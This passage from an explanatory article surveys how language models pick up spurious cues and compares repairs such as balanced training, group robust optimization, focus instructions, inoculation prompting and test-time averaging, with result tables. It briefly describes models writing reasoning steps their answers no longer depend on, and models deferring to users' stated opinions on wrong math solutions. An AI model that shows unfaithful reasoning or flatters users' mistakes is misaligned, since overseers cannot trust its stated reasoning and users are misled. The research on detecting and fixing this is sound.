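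Models trained on clean data based their answers on the step. The researchers then put random errors in 10% of the steps but only 1% of the questions. At first a model still used the step, because finishing from there took only subtraction, while working from the question took multiplication and subtraction. It was right about 90% of the time. Because training rewarded accurate predictions and the questions had fewer errors, the model later learned to work from the question and reached about 99%. It still wrote the step, but its answers no longer depended on it.

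A further experiment claims that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful, but its measure can't show this. The problems had the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → answer, with numbers wrapping around at 38. Wang and colleagues treated *c* = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut, replaced *d* at random, and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had skipped the step. But if *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *d* is. A perfect step-by-step calculator would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems and 8% of all problems. (The main text says unchanged answers were rarer on the shortcut problems, which conflicts with the paper's own definitions and its other results.)

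Changing a written reasoning step also can't show whether the cue shaped that step. Suppose a prompt says that a famous professor favors option C, and the model writes an argument for C. Its answer may depend on that argument, which may in turn depend on the professor's opinion. To find out, a tester would have to remove the opinion from the prompt and see whether the argument changes.

### Training on balanced groups

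The simplest repair is to change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The "please" example has only 50 polite urgent messages and 50 curt ones that can wait, and 450 in each of the other two groups. A developer could keep 50 messages from each group, or keep everything and count each message from the two smaller groups nine times. Either way, a model that weighs the evidence perfectly would ignore "please" and score 80%, no matter how customers' manners change.

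The rare groups may be too small for this. For *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) needed biographies of attorneys and paralegals balanced by gender, but the collection's training data had 13,064 male attorneys and only 173 male paralegals. They made up the shortage by having a language model change the gender in other biographies.

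**Group distributionally robust optimization** keeps the data but changes the goal. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. This method minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of E[ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) | group *g*],

where θ stands for the model's weights, *g* for a group such as "polite and urgent", and ℓ for the loss on a text *x* with label *y*. In practice, training repeats three steps:

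1. Measure the loss on each group in the current batch.
2. Raise the importance of groups with a high loss, and rescale so that the importances add up to one.
3. Update the model using the losses weighted by these importances.

In the "please" example, a model that combines cue and content has an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for the content-only model, so ordinary training selects the combined model. But the combined model's loss on messages that break the pattern is 1.67, while the content-only model's is 0.50 in every group. The content-only model therefore does better on the robust objective. Training with this objective can fail if a large model memorizes the rare messages, because every group's training loss then approaches zero and there is little left to reduce. Developers need to limit memorization, for example by stopping training early or penalizing large weights.

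**Last-layer retraining** is meant for a model that has already learned the core feature but gives the cue too much weight. The developer trains the model normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This takes much less compute than full retraining. It is the same as fitting a linear probe on balanced examples, which removed the format shortcut in the earlier example with four activations. If gradient starvation has kept the core feature out of the activations, refitting the final layer can't restore it.

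All three methods need examples sorted by cue and label. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by giving less weight to training examples whose gradients point away from the direction that would improve performance on a validation set. Nobody has to identify the cue, but the validation set must follow the true rule, so someone must still be able to recognize correct reasoning. The method also removes the part of a poorly aligned gradient that lies along the validation gradient, which is the helpful part when the alignment is weak but positive. The tests used a tiny transformer and artificial tasks in which a shortcut rule had set 70% of the training labels, so some labels were wrong.

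### Telling the model what to ignore

A user who knows the cue could ask a model to ignore it. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, train models to follow such requests. Each training example comes with an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or both. The target is the true label when the instruction is to ignore the cue, and the label the cue suggests when the instruction is to focus on it. Training on both cases teaches the model to connect the instruction with the feature.

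They tested this on sentence pairs from MultiNLI, using the type of source, such as fiction or travel writing, as the cue. Three models usually gave the right label when instructed to ignore the source or focus on the meaning, even when the source was misleading. Accuracy stayed above 80% on types of text that weren't in the training data, including face-to-face conversation. But source and label were uncorrelated in the training data, so the result shows that a model can learn to follow the instruction, but it doesn't show that the instruction would undo a shortcut learned from skewed data.

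*Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), describes a way to train on skewed data. The training prompt asks for the unwanted behavior, and the prompt used afterwards leaves that request out. In one experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data but tended to have low ones in the test data. Telling Llama 3 8B during training to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. One explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the correlation, so learning it as a general rule improves the model's training predictions less.

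The instruction has to describe the cue well. Vague instructions and instructions about an unrelated concept worked much worse. In a test on agreeing with users' wrong answers to math problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### Averaging over edited versions

Matton and colleagues' own method needs no retraining. It writes a version of each text for every value of the cue, asks the model about each one, and averages the answers:

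*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ × *M*(*x*ₛ),

where *x*ₛ is the text edited to have cue value *s*, *M*(*x*ₛ) is the model's probability for the label, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to one. Because the model always sees every version, the original cue no longer affects the result, provided that the weights don't depend on it.

If a message's content favors "urgent" by 4 to 1, the content alone justifies an 80% chance that the message is urgent. In the "please" example, the perfect weigher gives such a message a 31% chance of being urgent with "please" and 97% without. Averaging these equally gives 64%, which is above one half, as it should be, but too low.

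The best weight for each version is the probability that a training message with this content has that cue. Here, 26% of messages whose content suggests urgency contain "please" and 74% don't, so the weighted average is 0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 97%, or 80%. Matton and colleagues prove that these weights give the best possible prediction that ignores the cue, under four assumptions. The edits must change only the cue, the model must have learned the training probabilities correctly, cue and content must be unrelated once the label is known, and only the link between cue and label may change between training and use.

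A user usually can't see the training data, so the researchers propose two substitutes:

- **Likelihood weights:** weight each version by how probable the language model finds its text. These match the best weights if the model has learned how common each kind of text was in training, and the edits are equally natural apart from the cue.
- **Equal weights:** average the versions equally. This ranks texts in the same order as the best predictor, but the probabilities can be wrong, as with the 64%.

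An automatic procedure uses unlabeled texts to choose between likelihood weights and equal weights. It selects likelihood weights only if the cue changes the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, no version of the typical text gets more than 80% of the weight, and the weights fit the model's predictions (a rank correlation of at least 0.5). Otherwise, it uses equal weights.

The researchers fine-tuned six open models on two tasks, each with a planted cue. In one task, the models judged whether a math solution was correct, and the cue was the user's opinion, which came after the solution. In the other, they told attorneys from paralegals, and the cue was gender. In training, 95% of wrong solutions came with the opinion that they were wrong, and 95% of attorneys were men. The researchers trained some models to predict all the text and others to predict only the answer. The test reversed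 both patterns. The table gives the average AUROC, where a score below 0.5 means the model ranks cases backward.

| | Math, all text | Math, answer only | Occupation, all text | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood weights | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Automatic choice | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
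| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

The method produces large gains and nearly matches balanced training on occupations. Likelihood weights worked better for models that had learned to predict the whole text, as the theory suggests.

Accuracy is less impressive on math. For models trained only on the answer, the automatic choice was right 52% of the time, compared with 72% for balanced training. This is partly because the average gives equal weight to three versions of the text, in which the opinion is "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". In training, both "correct" and "unsure" mostly accompanied correct solutions, so two of the three versions push the average toward "correct". If the content alone gave a solution a 50% chance of being correct, the average would be 65%.

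Ignoring a cue also lowers scores while the cue still works. When the math test kept the training pattern, models trained on all the text scored 0.961 without the repair and 0.725 with it.

The same models depended heavily on the user's opinion even before fine-tuning. They scored 0.113 on the reversed math test, and equal weights raised this to 0.609. On occupations, equal weights raised the score only from 0.762 to 0.792.

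### What the repairs require

Test-time averaging is the easiest fix for someone who uses a model but didn't train it. Averaging with equal weights requires only the model's probability for each label, while weighting by likelihood also requires its probabilities for the text.

| Repair | Labeled examples | Retraining | Knowledge of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Yes | Whole model | Its value in each example |
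| Group robust optimization | Yes | Whole model | Its value in each example |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Final layer | Its value in that set |
| Focus instructions | Yes | Whole model or a small add-on | The label it suggests in each example |
| Inoculation prompts | Yes | Whole model or a small add-on | A description in words |
| Test-time averaging | No | None | Its possible values, and a way to edit them |

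Every method in the table requires someone to identify the cue first. Suppressing that cue may also lead a model to rely on a different one, as Lamparth and colleagues argue about reward models.

The evidence from real conversations is limited. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on real replies to Reddit posts. Inoculation made the model's replies less hostile, but hostility in that study was an unwanted behavior, not a cue for a label. Lamb and colleagues' conversational material consisted of sentence pairs. Matton and colleagues added one artificial opinion to each math solution. Zhang and Yu's mixed-style training used real customer messages, but they hadn't shown that style was acting as a shortcut.

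Whole conversations would also be harder to edit. A rule can replace "I think this solution is correct" exactly, but changing a customer's tone can also change the meaning, and the other speaker's replies may still reflect the original tone.
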